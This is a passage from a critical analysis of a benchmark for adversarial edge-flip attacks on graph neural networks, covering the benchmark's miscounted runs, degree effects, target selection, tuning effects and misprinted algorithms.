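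The victim in step 7 probably restarts from the same random seed as in step 3. On Chameleon, another graph of Wikipedia pages, the defence GNNGuard removes every edge, so no flip can affect its predictions. Its misclassification rate there is exactly zero under both poisoning and evasion. The targets include the nodes with the smallest margins, and retraining from new weights would probably have caused a few of them to be misclassified. Reusing the seed is sensible because any new error then comes from the altered graph rather than from randomness in retraining.

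The zero on Chameleon also shows a weakness of the misclassification rate. The rate covers only nodes that the victim classifies correctly before the attack, so a model that did not use the graph would look perfectly robust, however low its accuracy. Readers therefore need to see the clean accuracy as well.

### What the 453,461 training runs include

Ngo and colleagues report 453,461 experiments and define an experiment as one training of a victim model. Their own breakdown adds up to less:

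| | Printed total | Sum of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Model selection | 354,501 | 340,350 |
| Evaluation of attacks | 98,960 | 92,210 |
| Together | 453,461 | 432,560 |

The first total is too high by 14,151, the number of hyperparameter combinations, which someone seems to have added to the number of training runs. The second total includes 9,000 expected runs for the attacks on features, but the paper lists only 2,250 as carried out.

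Even the corrected sum understates the number of models trained. The paper counts 15 runs for every cell of a results table, but a poisoning cell needs a retrained victim for each of its 750 attacks. The main table for undefended victims on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed has 420 poisoning cells, which the paper counts as 6,300 runs, although the procedure requires 315,000 retrainings. The corrected sum is best read as a measure of how many settings the study covers.

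### Why well-connected nodes resist

Suppose a model averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, and predicts the right class if the average is positive. All the scores are 1 until the attacker adds one hostile neighbour with a score of −3. For a node with two neighbours and one with twenty, the average drops from 1 to:

two neighbours: (3 · 1 − 3) / 4 = 0

twenty neighbours: (21 · 1 − 3) / 22 ≈ 0.82

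With d original neighbours and k hostile ones, the average is (d + 1 − 3k) / (d + 1 + k), which is negative when k exceeds (d + 1)/3. One flip therefore defeats only a node with at most one neighbour, while five flips defeat a node with up to 13 neighbours, and eight are needed for a node with 20. *Cluster Attack* (2021) describes an attack that links fake nodes to its targets. It reports generally lower success on targets with more links and suggests the same cause.

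The benchmark's results on Cora and Citeseer follow this pattern. The table gives misclassification rates under evasion, averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over the four undefended victims, with their spreads in points:

| Links of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% ± 13 | 84% ± 13 |
| 3 | 79% ± 12 | 71% ± 14 |
| 5 | 61% ± 16 | 47% ± 15 |
| 8 | 50% ± 14 | 26% ± 18 |
| 9 | 29% ± 27 | 12% ± 14 |
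| 12 | 47% ± 41 | 19% ± 21 |
| 14 | 6% ± 16 | 0% ± 0 |
| 15 | 18% ± 24 | 1% ± 4 |

The success rate clearly falls as degree rises, but unevenly. On Cora, nodes with 12 links appear easier to attack than nodes with nine. The spread at 12 links is 41 points, close to the 50 expected from single attacks with a 47% chance of success, so many of the averaged values may come from one or two nodes. The table's caption doesn't state the budget, and a larger budget would move the whole decline towards higher degrees. Attacks on node features also succeed far more often on low-degree nodes (94.85% on average) than on high-degree ones (11.92%).

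Another way to measure resistance is to let the budget vary and find the fewest flips that fool the model. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) does this with the MiBTack attack on a GCN, using Cora and Citeseer. The number of flips needed rises with degree, but many nodes fall well below the trend and need fewer flips than half their degree. Nodes that need more flips also tend to have more confident and more accurate predictions. Because degree and confidence are both correlated with resistance, a table sorted by degree alone cannot separate their effects.

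The averaging example also fits the finding of *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that degree matters little when the budget is proportional to it, because the number of hostile neighbours required is proportional to d + 1. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) allowed d + 3 flips for a node of degree d and still found low-degree nodes easier to misclassify. That rule allows four flips per link for a node with one link but only 1.03 per link for a node with a hundred, which may explain part of the remaining effect. The strength of the attack also mattered, since the paper's own attack succeeded on the best-connected nodes and the weaker baselines never did.

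The evidence on untargeted attacks conflicts. Zhu and colleagues ran GreedyRBCD, compared the nodes whose predictions changed with those whose predictions held, and found that degree made an important difference. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports no clear preference for low-degree nodes among the successes of its untargeted attacks, and states that its results do not confirm the common belief that such attacks favour them.

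The 2018 paper on node embeddings showed that attacks on high-degree nodes are weak on Cora, one of the small graphs used in earlier tests. Ngo and colleagues nevertheless write that this weakness went undetected because those tests used small graphs. Elsewhere they acknowledge earlier evidence but call it anecdotal.

Their results on Squirrel count against their further inference that current attacks may work poorly on real networks, where nodes have many more links. By the benchmark's figures, Squirrel's nodes have about 83 links on average, compared with fewer than four on Cora, yet a single flip by PR-BCD misled an undefended GCN on 69.9% of targets. A possible reason is that neighbours in a heterophilic graph often point to different classes. If the 84 scores in the averaging example had a mean of only 0.03, they would sum to 2.5, and one hostile neighbour at −3 would reverse the prediction.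 A node's protection depends on the total evidence for its class, which grows with the number of links only if most of them agree.

### How the target list changes the scores

Ngo and colleagues measured the effect of target choice by repeating the tests on undefended victims with targets chosen without regard to degree. Including degree as a criterion lowered the misclassification rate by an average of 9.80 points (6.93 on Cora, 7.51 on Citeseer and 14.97 on PubMed). The largest drop was 26.9 points, for PGD under evasion against a GCN on PubMed with three flips.

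The order of the attacks can also change. The following rates, with ranks in brackets, are for evasion against a GCN on Cora with two flips. The right-hand column comes from subtracting the published differences.

| Attack | Degree included | Degree not included |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 53.9% (1) | 59.8% (1) |
| Nettack | 49.6% (2) | 49.0% (5) |
| GOttack | 49.3% (3) | 56.8% (2) |
| PGD | 48.0% (4) | 53.5% (3.5) |
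| FGA | 46.1% (5) | 53.5% (3.5) |
| SGA | 44.7% (6) | 47.5% (6) |
| L¹D-RND | 22.5% (7) | 26.2% (7) |

Nettack rises three places, although its rate hardly changes, because the other attacks' rates fall more. Over all three graphs and five budgets, its average rank against a GCN improves by 1.2 places under evasion and 1.67 under poisoning. Most rank changes against the other three victims are smaller than one place.

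The paper doesn't define the comparison list precisely. The baseline's 26.17% is 157 successes in 600 attacks, or 40 targets in each of 15 runs, which suggests the list follows Nettack's older rule of 40 nodes. But FGA's implied rate at one flip is 39.75%. No whole number of successes in 600 gives that figure, while 159 in 400 does, so some of the comparisons seem to use ten runs instead of 15.

If the comparison did use the older rule, the change in score follows from the rates of the separate groups. Write D₊ and D₋ for the rates on nodes with the most and fewest links, M₊ and M₋ for those on nodes with the largest and smallest margins, and U for the rate on random nodes. Then:

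new score − old score = 0.2 · (D₊ + D₋) − 0.05 · (M₊ + M₋) − 0.3 · U

In an invented example, attacks succeed on 10% of high-degree nodes, 90% of low-degree nodes, 40% and 90% of the nodes in the two margin groups, and 65% of random nodes. The new list then lowers the score from 65% to 59%. The success rate is 55 points lower on high-degree nodes than on random ones, but the new list also adds ten low-degree nodes, which are very easy to attack and hide much of this difference. The average fall of 9.8 points is therefore a poor measure of how strongly high-degree nodes resist attack.

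### A mix of groups or a random sample

Choosing targets from five groups ensures that every test includes hubs, which a random sample of 50 nodes from a sparse graph could easily miss. But the result still depends on how the targets are chosen, as it did under the older rule. The ten best-connected nodes make up about 0.5% of Cora's test set but 20% of the targets. On PubMed, they make up only 0.06% of the test set. PubMed's ten are likely to be more extreme because they are the top ten of 15,774 nodes, compared with 2,166 for Cora, so PubMed's larger drop may come partly from the selection rule.

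The low-degree group has the opposite problem, since some of the successful attacks there may cause errors that no classifier could avoid. In the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues, flipping one edge is on average enough to change the most likely class of a node with one edge, unless the node's features almost determine its class.

A random sample is better for estimating how often an attack succeeds on an ordinary node. The benchmark's random group could serve this purpose, but it contributes only 150 attacks per setting, enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within about eight percentage points. Reweighting the other four groups wouldn't help much, because they consist of nodes at the extremes and leave out those with average degrees and margins.

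A tester who wants both kinds of information could divide all the correctly classified test nodes into degree classes, sample each class and calculate:

overall rate = sum over classes of (share of the nodes in the class) · (rate in the class)

The class rates show where an attack works, and the weighted sum estimates its success on the whole test set. On a small graph, sampling may be unnecessary. The 2018 paper on node embeddings treated every node in Cora as a target. At the speed Ngo and colleagues measured, Nettack could compute one flip for each of Cora's 2,166 test nodes in about 14 minutes.

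### What tuning the victim changes

Ngo and colleagues also compared tuned victims with victims that used one fixed set of hyperparameters. In their text, tuning changes the misclassification rate by between −16.40 and 19.07 points, where a positive number means that the tuned victim made more errors. The average absolute change is 5.19 points. In their table, the changes range from −18.53 to 20.80.

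Tuning produced its largest increase and its largest decrease in attack success under poisoning with five flips. SGA misled a tuned GIN on 69.3% of Cora targets, compared with 48.5% for the fixed version. Nettack misled a tuned GraphSAGE on 42.3% of PubMed targets, compared with 60.8% for the fixed version. Tuning usually made victims more vulnerable to the published attacks on Cora and Citeseer, but it made GraphSAGE more robust on PubMed. It changed Nettack's poisoning rate against a GCN by at most 3.5 points on each of the three graphs, so a tester who tried only that combination would conclude that tuning hardly matters.

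For GIN on Cora, under poisoning with five flips, tuning reorders nearly the whole list:

| Attack | Tuned GIN | Fixed GIN |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 72.3% (1) | 58.4% (3) |
| Nettack | 71.9% (2) | 66.1% (1) |
| SGA | 69.3% (3) | 48.5% (6) |
| PR-BCD | 66.8% (4) | 56.1% (5) |
| GOttack | 66.7% (5) | 58.0% (4) |
| PGD | 54.8% (6) | 44.9% (7) |
| L¹D-RND | 45.3% (7) | 60.0% (2) |

The baseline beats every published attack except Nettack against the fixed victim, but comes last against the tuned one, more than nine points behind the next attack. The effect is milder on GIN and GraphSAGE, where tuning lowers the baseline's rate by 9.15 points and its position by 2.74 places on average. An untuned victim can therefore make a crude attack look competitive. The gaps between the leading attacks in the table are much smaller and may be due to chance.

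It is unclear why tuning has opposite effects on the baseline and the published attacks. Perhaps the fixed GIN was a poor model that made many predictions by small margins, so almost any change could flip them, while the tuned GIN resembled the surrogates more closely. Their clean accuracies would help test the first part of this explanation.

The surrogate and the target list may also have changed along with the victim's hyperparameters. The table's caption mentions only victims, but the accompanying text says the comparison left out model selection for surrogates too. This can't explain the baseline's fall, because the baseline uses no surrogate. The target list differs between the tuned and fixed victims because step 4 picks targets from the nodes that a particular trained victim classifies correctly. Target lists differ between architectures for the same reason, which could account for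 part of the difference between Nettack's average evasion rates of 44.8% on GraphSAGE and 48.5% on GIN.

Model selection also adds randomness. Cora's validation set has about 271 nodes, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Many of the 2,187 hyperparameter combinations for a GCN probably score within that distance of the best, and equally accurate models can differ in robustness. The grids for GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE also include the choice of combining neighbours by sum, mean or maximum. If a model takes the maximum, one adversarial neighbour with an extreme value can override all the others. Results could therefore vary widely if the victim's rule changes from split to split. Readers should be able to check this in the released hyperparameters.

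Tuning effort varied widely among the defences. GRAND had 4,374 combinations of settings and accounted for almost a third of all the model-selection runs, while GCORN had 27 combinations and Jaccard-GCN had six. All the tuning was for accuracy on the clean graph. This is realistic for an operator who expects no attack, but it may select settings that weaken a defence, such as a filter that removes hardly any links. A defence can therefore do badly in this benchmark and well in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, which also tuned for robustness, without either study being wrong.

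### Two likely slips in the printed algorithms

As printed, the benchmark's main algorithm records a 1 if the victim predicts the true class and a 0 otherwise, then reports the average as the success rate. This would measure accuracy under attack, which should fall as the budget grows. But the published rates rise. Under evasion against a GCN on Cora, Nettack's rate goes from 29.6% with one flip to 63.7% with five. The tables must therefore count errors, as described in the text, and the printed condition is reversed.

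The second slip may be more serious. The model selection algorithm passes the training and test nodes to the training function, whereas the main algorithm passes the training and validation nodes. If the code did this, it could use the test labels to decide when to stop training, which would give the tuned victims an unfair advantage on the nodes that later become targets. It is probably a misprint, because the algorithm's listed inputs include no test nodes and Ngo and colleagues write that selection uses only the training and validation sets. Unlike the reversed condition, this error would leave no obvious trace in the results, so anyone who builds on the benchmark should first check the call in the released code.

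### The authors' interest and the gaps in coverage

Most of GAB's authors also wrote GOttack, but the results don't obviously favour it. Against defended models on the three citation graphs, GOttack comes a distant second to Nettack (average ranks of 3.83 and 2.09 respectively). It comes sixth of seven in most tests of undefended models on Squirrel and Chameleon, and in the example with two flips on Cora, it drops one place under the new target list. Ngo and colleagues also say they don't intend to rank attacks, although they report average ranks throughout. Still, an author's interest can also influence which rivals and settings enter a study, so a replication by another group would be better evidence of impartiality than this disclaimer.

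Ngo and colleagues estimate that testing other initialisation schemes would require more than 446,000 further experiments, which seems to assume repeating almost the entire study. A smaller check would still be useful, such as training the four undefended victims on Cora with a second scheme. With five splits and three runs per split, this would take 60 training runs before the attacks begin.

The OGB-ArXiv results come from only one split, so we can't tell from them whether SGA would still lead on another. Ngo and colleagues measured the effects of tuning and target choice only on the three citation graphs, so it is unknown whether these effects occur on larger graphs.
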